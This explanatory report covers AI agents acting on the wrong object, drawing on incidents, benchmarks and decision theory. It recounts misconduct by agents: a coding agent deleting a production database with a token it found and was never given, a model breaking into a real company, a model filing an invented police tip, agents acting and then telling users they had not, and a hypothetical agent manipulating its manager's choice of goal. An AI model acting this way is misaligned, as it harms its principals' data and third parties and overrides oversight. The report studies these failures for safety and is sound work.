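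The third of the July incidents went differently. An unreleased research model also failed to reach its made-up target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It noticed only after the break-in that the system belonged to a cloud account with no connection to the exercise. From this it concluded that the target was real, and it stopped.

### PocketOS: an identifier and a token

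Unlike a name, which may fit several objects, an identifier refers to only one, but a reader can't tell from it what the object is or who depends on it. Long random identifiers protect against typing errors, since a mistyped one will almost certainly match nothing. But an agent usually copies identifiers from a list or a file, and if it copies the wrong one, that identifier will still match an object.

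The deletion at PocketOS, a car rental software company, happened on April 24, 2026. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. Crane wrote that an agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It ran into a credential mismatch, which generally means that one part of a system presents different login details from those another part expects. The agent decided on its own to fix this by deleting a volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data.

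The agent needed a token to do that, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He wrote that he had no idea it could also delete volumes and would never have stored it if he had known.

The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the token, the operation name volumeDelete, and a volume ID beginning with 3d2c42fb. The volume held PocketOS's production database, but nothing in the request indicated whether it belonged to staging or production. Railway's server required no confirmation. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, explains that the server treated the request like one from any customer's automated script.

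The company would have had 48 hours to undo the same deletion if it had been made through Railway's website, but requests sent directly by a program, as this one was, took effect immediately.

The backups seemed to be gone too. Crane quoted Railway's documentation, which warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and wrote that the most recent copy he could recover was three months old. PocketOS restored its service from that copy. On Saturday morning, car rental companies had no record of the customers who arrived to pick up vehicles. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, he wrote, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

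Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered the database and that the customer was running again "with all their data". Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a news report from April 30, attributes news of the recovery to both Crane and Railway. Crane's post is therefore a good source on the outage but out of date on the data loss. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps a second set of backups at another site for disasters, even if a customer hasn't set up any. The agent's request had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs, and Tom's Hardware interpreted Railway's post as accepting some blame.

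Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect a master key. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, but the creation process didn't make it obvious which to choose, and this one covered the whole account. Both describe a token with far more power than its purpose required. Even so, one of the narrower tokens might not have saved the database. If Crane needed to manage the live service's domains, he would presumably have chosen a token for the production environment, which also contained the volume. He needed a token limited to certain operations, and Abdelwahab mentions permissions that specific only for the route meant for outside applications.

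The token also changed the candidate set partway through the task. By searching the disk, the agent extended its access beyond what it had been granted, so its candidate set included everything that any usable token on that disk could reach.

### The wrong volume and the unrequested deletion

The agent at PocketOS made two mistakes that are easy to confuse, though either could have happened without the other. It deleted something when nobody had asked for a deletion. This is an over-scope error, in which an agent acts more broadly or destructively than its task required. It also made a wrong-object error, because what it deleted belonged to production and its task concerned staging.

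| | Agent deletes a staging volume | Agent deletes the production volume |
|---|---|---|
| Someone asked it to delete the staging volume | The task as instructed | Wrong-object error only |
| Nobody asked for a deletion | Over-scope error only | Both errors, as at PocketOS |

If the agent had deleted a staging volume, PocketOS might have lost only an afternoon's work, and Crane would probably not have written a post that millions of people viewed. But the agent would still have destroyed data on its own initiative. Abdelwahab stresses this error, writing that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database" and mistook deletion for a reasonable step toward fixing an unrelated problem.

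The wrong-object error is harder to reconstruct, because neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains where the agent got the volume ID. When Crane questioned it afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume ID. An agent's later explanation is weak evidence of what led to its choice, and this one leaves two possibilities open. The agent may have mistaken the production volume's ID for that of a separate staging volume. Or the two environments may have shared one volume, in which case the agent deleted the volume it meant to delete without realizing that production used it too. The second possibility resembles the case of Ralph, who knew Ortcutt under two descriptions without realizing that both fitted the same man. Comparing IDs more carefully would have prevented only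 the first mistake. To avoid the second, the agent needed to find out what used the volume.

Ji and colleagues, who cite PocketOS as a motivation for their benchmark, attribute the deletion to an instruction that did not enforce its limits, but this explains at most part of it. In their benchmark, the user asks for a change and may be unclear about what to change. At PocketOS, nobody had asked for a deletion, so nobody had a reason to say which volume to delete or spare. A user can say precisely what her own request applies to, but she can't do this for every step an agent might invent.

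General rules are supposed to cover those steps, and the agent had some. One that it quoted to Crane prohibited destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, so deleting a volume at Railway isn't a git command. The agent conceded that the deletion was far worse than any of the rule's examples, but applying the rule to the deletion required the same kind of judgment as picking the volume.

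### The visa forms and the police tip

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported a different set of mishaps, on real websites. It sorted them into four categories, one of which was submitting a sensitive form when the model should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

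In one case, an agent may have acted on the wrong system. According to Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026), a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports one application in May and nineteen in August, none of which the department had processed when the problem became known. Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) adds that the applications were incomplete and that the agents submitted them after practice environments failed to load.

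If Cross is right, this is the same pattern as in the attack on the real company. The intended object was unavailable, so the agent acted on something similar that it could reach. A practice site has to look like the real one to be useful, so the forms would have given the agent little help in telling the two apart. The web address would have been a better clue. The detail about the practice environments still needs confirmation because Anthropic chose not to name the organizations involved.

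On July 18, in the better-known case from the same report, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department in Philadelphia an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. This case did not involve a wrong object. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected webpages, one of which concerned the homicide and had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the perpetrator.

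Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's list of what the model was not to do. The list covered logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but Anthropic acknowledged that the list did not forbid submitting forms. The police said the tip was flagged as spam and went no further. Any page would do for this task, so the police page was a valid choice, and the agent's only mistake was what it did there.

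## How often agents guess the wrong object, and when they ask

PocketOS and the break-in at the real company were single accidents, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. The most detailed measurement comes from UnderSpecBench, a benchmark Ji and colleagues published in July 2026. It covers routine maintenance work, such as deleting stale branches from a code repository, rolling back a release or silencing an alert.

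### One job in 32 wordings

For each of 69 jobs, the researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction and derived 31 others from it by swapping phrases. They varied three things:

- Clarity of intent, at four levels. The clearest version states the action in full, while the vaguer ones leave out context and hint at a live system.
- Certainty of target, at four levels, from a unique name to "the old one".
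- Reach of the damage, at two levels. The same operation takes place either on a contained system or on a shared or production one, where a mistake affects other people.

That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings per job and 2,208 prompts in all. Only the wording changes within a job.

The agents worked in isolated containers, and nobody approved their commands. After each run, a program compared the state of the system before and after, using a list of what the agent should have changed and a list of what it should have left alone. If the agent did the intended thing and nothing else, the run was a safe success. Otherwise, the program could record a wrong-object error, an over-scope error or both.

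In this table, the "acted" column is a share of all runs. The other three columns are shares of the runs in which the agent acted.

| Wording | Acted | Safe success | Wrong object | Over-scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target uniquely named | 70.9% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target least certain | 59.5% | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Intent fully stated | 72.3% | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
| Intent vaguest | 58.5% | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
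| Damage contained | 65.5% | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Damage shared or in production | 64.0% | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

How clearly the instruction identified its target mattered most. With the wording that left the target least certain, three quarters of the agents' actions hit a wrong object, yet the agents acted only slightly less often than when they had a unique name. Multiplying the share of runs in which agents acted by the share of actions that hit a wrong object gives an error rate of about 7% of all runs with a unique name and about 45% with the least certain wording. Vague intent did less harm, and Ji and colleagues found that agents could recover from it when the target was unique.

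The rise in over-scope errors partly reflects double counting, because the benchmark also records an over-scope error when an agent touches something with a different owner. The overlap follows from the table, since every run in which the agent acted was either a safe success or an error. Over-scope errors without a wrong-object error made up 22.5% of actions when the name was unique and 16.3% when the wording was least certain, so the whole increase came from runs that also hit a wrong object. The 22.5% is still high for instructions that named their target in full, and a better description of the object wouldn't have prevented those errors.

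How far the damage could spread made almost no difference to whether the agents acted or how well they did. Over-scope rates did vary with the kind of system, however. They ranged from 14.4% to 37.6% where a job changed one self-contained thing, such as a branch or a file. They reached 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring, where changing a shared setting affects much more than the item the user named.

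### When the agents asked

Instead of acting, an agent could ask the user a question, refuse, or stop after an analysis or trial run. Refusals were rare, at most 2.5% of runs for any pairing of model and harness. How often the agents asked varied enormously:

| Harness and model | Asked | Acted | Made an error, of all runs | Made an error, of runs where it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% |
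| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. The paper's abstract reports that "55.8–67.8% of runs" cross a boundary, but that percentage is calculated from only the runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, 27.0–46.3% cross a boundary.

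The harness made a large difference for Codex-5.1-mini. The model asked three times as often in Codex, its maker's own harness, as in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking. Despite the extra questions, the model made errors in about 32% of all runs in both harnesses, and its safe successes fell from 25.3% in OpenCode to 15.5% in Codex. It seems to have asked in many cases it would otherwise have got right, and still guessed in the cases it got wrong.

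Agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but vaguer intent had no such steady effect. With Haiku in Claude Code, the share of runs with a question rose from 30.2% at the clearest level of intent to 63.1% at the third, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues attribute this difference to the agent having something definite to ask when the target is uncertain. For example, an agent that sees four branches can ask which one the user means, whereas a vague purpose doesn't suggest any particular question.

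These rates don't predict how often agents fail in real work. Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and nobody was there to stop a bad command. The heavier services were imitations, without the colleagues and history that often help a real engineer work out which branch is the old one. Each job also had only one accepted answer, so a defensible alternative could count as an error. The comparison between wordings is more reliable than any single rate, since these conditions were the same for every wording.

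### Stronger models

Related tests of larger models isolate the choice of object less cleanly. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, one task was sound and the other differed by a single change that made it wrong to act, such as a missing detail or a conflict between two records. A model earned credit for a pair only if it carried out the sound task and held back on the other, so a model that always acted or always refused would score zero.

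The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59.1% of those where they should have held back. The strongest models did poorly on ambiguous actions, one of the categories closest to this report's subject. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each got 33.3%, and Opus 4.7 got 50.0%. GLM-5, an open model, did best with 53.3%. Each category had only 30 to 39 pairs, so small differences between models mean little.

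Liu and colleagues also found that models held back about as reliably when a task would change something (63.0% of cases) as when it only called for a report (62.0%). As in UnderSpecBench, the possible damage hardly affected whether they acted. In 2.6% of the runs where a model should have held back, it acted and then told the user that it had not. Seven models canceled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

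In a newer test, *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, for a total of 20,160 runs. The agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs when they had complete information, 27.8% when the instructions were ambiguous about context, such as which customer or data source to use, and 19.4% when that information was missing. GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller Luna led with complete information but came fourth and fifth on average across the incomplete versions of the tasks.

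Most failures in *AM-Bench* were unfinished tasks, and the agents followed the rules in about 92% of runs with unclear context. They had only five minutes and nobody answered their questions, so an agent that rightly asked and waited counted as unsuccessful. Huang and colleagues estimated that answers would have raised success by 6.6 points with ambiguous context and 9.6 with missing context. The gains are modest because the agents seldom asked. With three of the harnesses, agents asked questions in an average of 8.5–10.7% of runs with incomplete instructions, and with the fourth, NullClaw, in 26.6%.

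The developers' own results suggest that training can help. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test resembles the case in which Claude couldn't reach the made-up company and attacked the real one, but it poses a different problem from choosing among four authorized volumes. OpenAI also cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

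Some of the errors may occur because agents don't look first. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that the most common fault was acting without reading the files a task depended on, or after misreading them. This occurred in up to 67.5% of file management cases and up to 98.5% of tasks involving the wider system.

### People seldom ask either

A careful human assistant would be a natural standard for these agents. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied how people behave, using 100 recorded dialogues in which one player, the architect, tells another, the builder, how to assemble a structure in Minecraft. Experts had marked the phrases that could refer to more than one thing.

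The human builders asked many questions, mostly about the task, such as what color a block should be. They almost never asked what an ambiguous phrase referred to. In 16 cases, a phrase could mean more than one object in the scene, such as "the red end" of a row of blocks that was red at both ends. The builders asked about none of them. The best of the language models given the same dialogues, Llama 3.3 70B, asked a relevant question in five cases.

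The comparison favors the models, because their instructions said that they "MUST include a question" if anything was potentially unclear, and 16 cases is a small sample. The people also had good reason to guess rather than ask. Many of the ambiguities were harmless, as when an architect says "that's perfect" without specifying what. When a builder did guess wrong, the architect could say so and the builder could move the block. In one dialogue, the builder misunderstood "the previous one", and the architect replied, "not the one you just placed". Fixing a misplaced block takes only a few seconds, so guessing is often quicker than asking.

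### The rule for asking

The same reasoning gives a rule for agents. Let p be the probability that the agent's best candidate is the right object, L the loss from acting on a wrong one, and c the cost of asking a question, including the user's time and the delay. L and c must be in the same unit, such as dollars.

If the agent acts now, it loses nothing with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, it pays c and then acts on the right object, assuming that the user's answer settles the matter. It should therefore ask when

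(1 − p)L > c

Suppose the agent is 95% sure which volume is the old staging one, a wrong deletion would cost $10,000, and a question costs $5. Deleting without asking has an expected loss of 0.05 × $10,000 = $500, a hundred times the cost of the question. The agent can skip the question only if p, its probability of being right, is at least 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of asking and L is the loss from a wrong deletion.

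| Loss from a wrong act | Confidence needed to skip a $5 question |
|---|---|
| $20 | 75% |
| $500 | 99% |
| $10,000 | 99.95% |
| $1,000,000 | 99.9995% |

No single confidence threshold can be right both when a mistake would misplace a block and when it would delete a database. The agents in UnderSpecBench asked more when the target was less certain (p), but they largely ignored how much harm a wrong guess would do (L).

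An answer often doesn't settle the matter. The engineer may not remember which volume is which, and her answer may only raise the agent's chance of being right from p to q, where q is less than 1. Asking is then worth (q − p)L, which is zero if no answer could change the agent's choice. If her answer takes the agent from 95% to 97%, asking is worth $200, still more than the $5 it costs.

Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a general version for language model agents. Let V(b) be the expected value of the best action available to an agent with beliefs b, and let b_y be its beliefs after hearing answer y. The value of a question is

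Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The agent asks the question with the highest value, as long as that exceeds c. If a wrong act is worth −L, a right one is worth 0 and the answer always identifies the object, the formula reduces to (1 − p)L.

The loss L also depends on what happens after a mistake. If the user will notice the mistake and can easily reverse it, L is only the effort of correcting it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an agent that takes later correction into account. When users could easily correct its answers, it calculated that asking first was often pointless. An immediate deletion without a backup can't be reversed in this way.

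The cost c also varies. When one person supervises many agents, answering one takes attention away from the rest. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies this situation, where an agent can search for the missing information itself to save the person's attention, or continue with other work while it waits for an answer. The same inequality applies to searching, usually with a much smaller c. Reading a volume's tags and checking which machines use it costs a fraction of a cent, so an agent should nearly always do that before asking anyone.

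If nobody is available to ask at night, the agent can compare (1 − p)L with the cost of leaving the job until morning. For an old staging volume, that cost is one more night's storage fee.

### Estimating p

The rule is simple arithmetic once the agent has a value for p. A language model has no direct readout of p, so researchers have tried several ways to get a value.

The easiest way to decide when an agent should ask is to have the model state its confidence. But a single number doesn't separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about how to do it, and only the first is a reason to ask the user. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore had models report two numbers, one for confidence in the next action and one for how incomplete the request was. If the second reached 0.5, the agent had to ask.

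Matsnev tested this on five models, with 100 tasks for each combination of model and benchmark, after removing details from half of the tasks. In a simulated household, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 48% of the incomplete requests, and 94% of its questions were justified. In a simulated web shop, it asked for clarification on only 10.5% of the incomplete requests, and most of its questions concerned requests that were complete. This may be because "Put a mug somewhere" is visibly incomplete, whereas a request for a shirt reads like a normal order even without the color. The extra reporting slightly reduced the share of tasks the agents completed, from 28.6% with a single confidence score to 27.0%, averaged over all models and benchmarks.

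Another method is to run the model many times and count how often it chooses the same object. If it chooses one volume in eight runs out of ten, p is roughly 0.8. Matsnev considers this too slow and expensive for every step of a long task. The method also measures only consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake in all ten runs would still get a high p.

Dong and colleagues have the model list what the user might mean and assign each possibility a probability. The model then works out how each possible answer to a question would change those probabilities, and uses this to calculate whether the question is worth asking. In tests that included a guessing game, medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned confidence threshold in 18 of 20 conditions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a similar method. On household planning tasks, their agent satisfied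 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did better than an agent that always asked.

Ordinary reasoning models don't seem to do this on their own. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that these models asked fewer questions as they put more effort into reasoning. Madge and colleagues had found that models asked more when they reasoned, but their models were older, mostly smaller, and told to ask about anything unclear. Longer reasoning may make a model more confident in one interpretation.

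A model can also learn when to ask. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate model to ask questions on an agent's behalf. They rewarded the model according to how much the answer raised the probability it gave to the user's true goal. This improved the agents' success rate by 3.7% on simulated customer service tasks. But the model asks its questions after the agent has made a tool call and seen the result, which is too late if the call deleted something.

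### When the agent is sure and wrong

All of these methods need a roughly correct estimate of p. A model's estimates are calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a calibrated estimate can still be useless. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% is calibrated, but its reports don't help decide when to ask.

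Language models usually overstate their confidence. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents halfway through long tasks reported 77% confidence on average but succeeded in 31% of those tasks. In Matsnev's tests of GPT-5.1, the model's stated confidence exceeded its success rate for every method on every benchmark. The typical gap ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points.

A model's confidence scores are more reliable for ranking candidates than for estimating how likely each one is to be right. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) examined 23,391 candidate answers to mathematics problems. The model's mean confidence was 79% and its accuracy was 52%, but it tended to give correct answers higher scores than wrong ones. Rescaling the scores against known results removed about half of the calibration error. Rescaling requires a record of past choices and whether they were right,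 which few companies keep for deletions.

Choosing from a long list makes the problem worse. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), a model scored answers to questions. When it scored a single answer at 80–90% confidence, the answer was correct 92% of the time. When it picked the highest-scoring of 32 answers, picks in the same confidence range were correct only 78% of the time. Every score contains some error, and picking the highest score favors answers that the model scored too high. The same should happen to an agent that scores 32 volumes and deletes the one that looks most like old staging.

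The rule fails when an agent is overconfident and a mistake would be expensive. Suppose the agent reports 99.99% confidence about the $10,000 deletion. The expected loss appears to be $1, so it skips the $5 question. If it is right only 90% of the time in such cases, the expected loss is actually $1,000. Overconfidence is hard to rule out by testing, because confirming that an agent is right 99.95% of the time takes about 6,000 trials without an error. For a loss that large, the practical policy is for the agent to ask or check regardless of its confidence.

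An agent can also be overconfident because it hasn't seen the right object, since it can divide its probability only among the candidates it knows about. If its search returns one volume tagged "staging" and the intended volume has no tag, the agent sees a single match and no reason to ask. The rise in questions in UnderSpecBench came from cases where the agent could see several candidates. When the agent sees only one candidate and it is wrong, it will discover the mistake only if it checks something besides the match, such as who owns the volume or what is still using it.

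## When the object changes between the instruction and the act

An agent can choose the right object and still act on the wrong one, because time passes between the choice and the act. A colleague may start using the old staging volume while the agent is still writing the deletion command. Somebody may plant a lookalike for the agent to find. The agent's own actions may also make an object fit the description when it didn't before.

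### The gap between checking and acting

Security researchers call this gap "time of check to time of use". In the classic case, a program with special privileges checks that a user may write to the file at a certain path, then opens whatever file is at that path. If someone swaps the file in between, the program opens a file it never checked.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the flaw for agents that use web browsers. Let Bind(a, s) be the object that action a refers to when the page is in state s. If s_c is the state when the agent checks the page and s_u the state when it acts, the flaw occurs when

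s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

The agent sends exactly the action it planned, but the action now has a different referent.

An ordinary program may need only a tiny fraction of a second between finding an object and acting on it. A language model takes longer because it has to read what it found and write out what to do next. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed an agent on ten desktop tasks and found an average of 6.5 seconds between the screenshot and the click, with a range of 3.2 to 13.2 seconds. If a person has to approve the action, the gap lasts until they do.

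Suppose a list of volumes changes once every 10 minutes on average, at random moments, and the agent acts 30 seconds after reading it. The expected number of changes in that time is 0.5/10 = 0.05, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5%. In general, for a gap of length t and an average time T between changes:

chance of a change = 1 − e^(−t/T)

| Time between reading the list and acting | Chance that the list has changed |
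|---|---|
| 0.13 seconds | 0.02% |
| 6.5 seconds | 1.1% |
| 30 seconds | 4.9% |
| 10 minutes | 63% |
| 1 hour | 99.8% |

Most of these changes won't matter. If the list has 20 volumes and each change affects one of them at random, the chance that a change affects the agent's volume within 30 seconds is only about 0.25%. Real changes aren't random, though. An attacker would time a change deliberately, and an engineer may ask for a cleanup because her team is reorganizing its storage, in which case her colleagues are probably working on the same volumes.

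### What agents do when the object changes

Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office software in *Mind the Gap*, the first study of this flaw in language-model agents. In 56 of them, an early step reads something, such as a calendar, and a later step relies on it being unchanged. An error is possible in each of these tasks, but the figure doesn't measure how often agents make one.

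Jiang and colleagues tested how ten open-source agents handle such changes, using nine pages they had built and five real websites. On the built pages, they timed each change to happen after the agent looked at the page but before it acted. All ten agents failed on at least one type of change.

The failures depended on how the agent identified its object. Seven of the agents clicked on a position on the screen, so when a late-loading advertisement shifted the page, they clicked on whatever had moved into that position. The other three referred to a button or link by its identifier in the page's code. These agents were robust to layout changes, and if the intended button had disappeared, the action usually failed instead of affecting something else.

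An identifier didn't help when the object stayed in place but stopped fitting the description. In one case, the agent was told to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The agent saw a price of $500, the page refreshed to show $700, and the agent bought the ticket. All ten agents failed in cases of this type. They also failed with one-time passwords and similar steps that expired while the agent was still planning. In those cases, an agent that simply retries can keep failing indefinitely.

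The researchers arranged the changes, so these results show how agents respond to a change but not how often one occurs in ordinary use. The evidence is also limited, since *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, found only these two studies of the flaw.

### Acting only if the object is still as it was

Telling the agent to be careful does little. Jiang and colleagues added a warning about page changes to one agent's instructions, but the agent still failed in every case. Lilienthal and Hong had a model rewrite users' requests to discourage plans that check first and act later, which reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.

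Checking for changes just before acting works better. Jiang and colleagues recorded changes to the page while the same agent was planning, and canceled its action if they found any. The share of cases in which the agent failed fell from 100% to 0%, with each case run ten times. The check took less than 0.05 seconds and shortened the gap from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds. But a check can catch only the changes it is designed to detect. Xu found that comparing screenshots before a click caught the visible changes in the tests but almost none of those that left the screen looking the same.

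Lilienthal and Hong shortened the gap another way, from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, by fusing two steps into a single tool with no model reasoning in between. All their remedies together reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%, partly because their automatic detector missed most of the risky pairs of steps.

The system that holds the object has to check it and act on it in one indivisible step to close the gap completely. The agent sends the command with the state it saw, for example "delete this volume if it is still unattached and nobody has written to it since 14:02". If the condition still holds, the system deletes the volume. Otherwise it rejects the command and returns the reason, and the agent looks again. Many databases support this with a version number that increases with every change, so the agent only has to send the number it read.

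AWS applies one such condition when it refuses to delete an attached volume, but the agent can't add others to the command. Web browsers have no similar check for clicks, and Jiang and colleagues propose that browsers accept a precondition along with an action, such as the identity and position of the button. The Harpy uses a weaker version of the same idea, because it keeps checking one condition until it strikes and aborts if the radar stops emitting.

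The condition has to include the facts that made the object fit the description. In the earlier example, somebody moved the customer invoices onto the old staging volume. The volume's ID didn't change, so a condition that mentions only the ID would allow the deletion. A condition that nothing has changed would prevent it, but would also block many harmless actions. Jiang and colleagues warn that advertisements and other moving parts of a page can set off their monitor. A team that gets too many false alarms may turn the check off.

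A condition also can't correct a bad choice. If the agent picked the wrong volume and nobody has changed it since, the condition holds and the server deletes the volume.

### Decoys and the Atlantic Conveyor

On May 25, 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft fired Exocet anti-ship missiles at a group of British ships that included two aircraft carriers. The missiles hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a merchant ship. The British commander's official despatch, published in the London Gazette (1982), lists the ship's cargo as helicopters, support equipment and stores, including material for a forward airstrip. Twelve people died, including the ship's master.

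An Exocet, like a Harpoon, flies toward an expected position and then searches with its own radar. To confuse that radar, warships fire chaff, a cloud of reflective material that looks like another ship. A British minister told Parliament that the ships fired chaff and the missiles "failed to acquire a warship" (Hansard, 1983). The missiles instead homed in on the Atlantic Conveyor, which lay near the limit of their search area.

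Gordon Brooks, who had served as an officer on the Atlantic Conveyor, pieced together a more detailed account from ships' logs, declassified reports and witnesses' letters in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?* (Brooks, 2022). In his account, the pilots saw two large ships behind a small one on their radar and selected the largest, probably the carrier Hermes. The small ship, the frigate Ambuscade, fired chaff. The missiles probably locked on to chaff briefly, flew through it, lost their lock and searched again. Hermes was now facing them bow first, which reduced its radar echo, and was trailing its own chaff. The Atlantic Conveyor was side-on to the missiles, and at least one turned toward it.

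Under the agreed plan, the ship would turn its stern to any missiles. The inquiry into its loss found that an order from Hermes had instead put it on a heading of 040°, which exposed its side. Brooks suspects a miscommunication. The order may have been meant as a turn of 40° to port, which would have taken the ship from its course of 170° to 130°, with its stern to the missiles as planned, but Brooks has no direct evidence of this.

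Other accounts differ on important points. Admiral Woodward, who commanded the group, wrote that the pilots had probably fired at Ambuscade, and that the Atlantic Conveyor's captain had ordered the turn himself to present the stern. But neither Woodward nor Brooks nor the minister says that the pilots chose the Atlantic Conveyor.

Chaff protected the ships that had it by drawing the missiles away from the best match or hiding that match, but the missiles kept searching. They went on to the next candidate, the Atlantic Conveyor, which had no chaff launchers because there had been no time to fit them. Woodward noted in a war diary that using merchant ships as "spare targets" was probably not a good idea unless they also had chaff. A missile designed to stop searching after losing its first lock would not have hit the Atlantic Conveyor, but chaff would have defeated it every time.

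People can also plant false candidates for software agents. Someone might publish a package with a name very similar to a popular package's, or write a shop listing to fit the requests that agents commonly receive. This undermines the earlier calculation of wrong matches, which assigned every wrong object the same small chance of being accepted as a match. Someone who designs an object to match can raise that chance close to 1, and can plant many such objects.

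A stricter match threshold doesn't help against a good fake. Making the action conditional doesn't help either, because the fake was already there when the agent checked and hasn't changed since. The agent needs to check something the other person can't easily copy, such as which account published the package, or choose only from a list its principal approved beforehand.

### When the agent changes what fits

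Suppose an engineer tells an agent to delete every volume that isn't attached to a machine. The agent finds one that is attached, detaches it and deletes it. The volume fit the description when the agent sent the deletion command, but only because the agent had detached it. A check at that moment that the volume was unattached would have passed.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies a general form of this problem, in which an agent learns what its goal is while working toward it. The paper is about reward functions, which score everything that could happen, but an open referent in a task description has the same effect, because the agent doesn't know what will count as success until something fixes the referent.

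Consider an agent that must serve whichever project a manager picks. One project is easy and would earn the agent 10, while the other is hard and would earn it 4. The manager is equally likely to pick either. If the agent leaves the choice alone, it expects

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

If the agent can steer her toward the easy project, for instance by showing her a gloomy report on the hard one, it gets 10. Steering gains the agent 3, so it would steer her whenever doing so lost it less than that. It would then serve the chosen project faithfully, and anyone who looked only at its later work would find nothing wrong.

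Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behavior can shift what it should expect its goal to be. To state this exactly, let h be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and let e(h) be the average of the possible reward functions, each weighted by its probability after h. Let π be the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The process is unriggable if, from any point onward,

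Σ P(h | π) e(h)

is the same for every policy π. The manager's choice fails this test. A policy of leaving her alone gives an even mix of the two projects, while a policy of steering gives the easy one for certain.

A stricter property is that the process is uninfluenceable, which means that facts about the world outside the agent's control settle the goal and the agent only discovers them. If μ stands for a possible world and R for a reward function, the probabilities must have the form

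P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the possible worlds. What the agent does can affect how much it learns about which world it is in, but not which goal belongs to that world.

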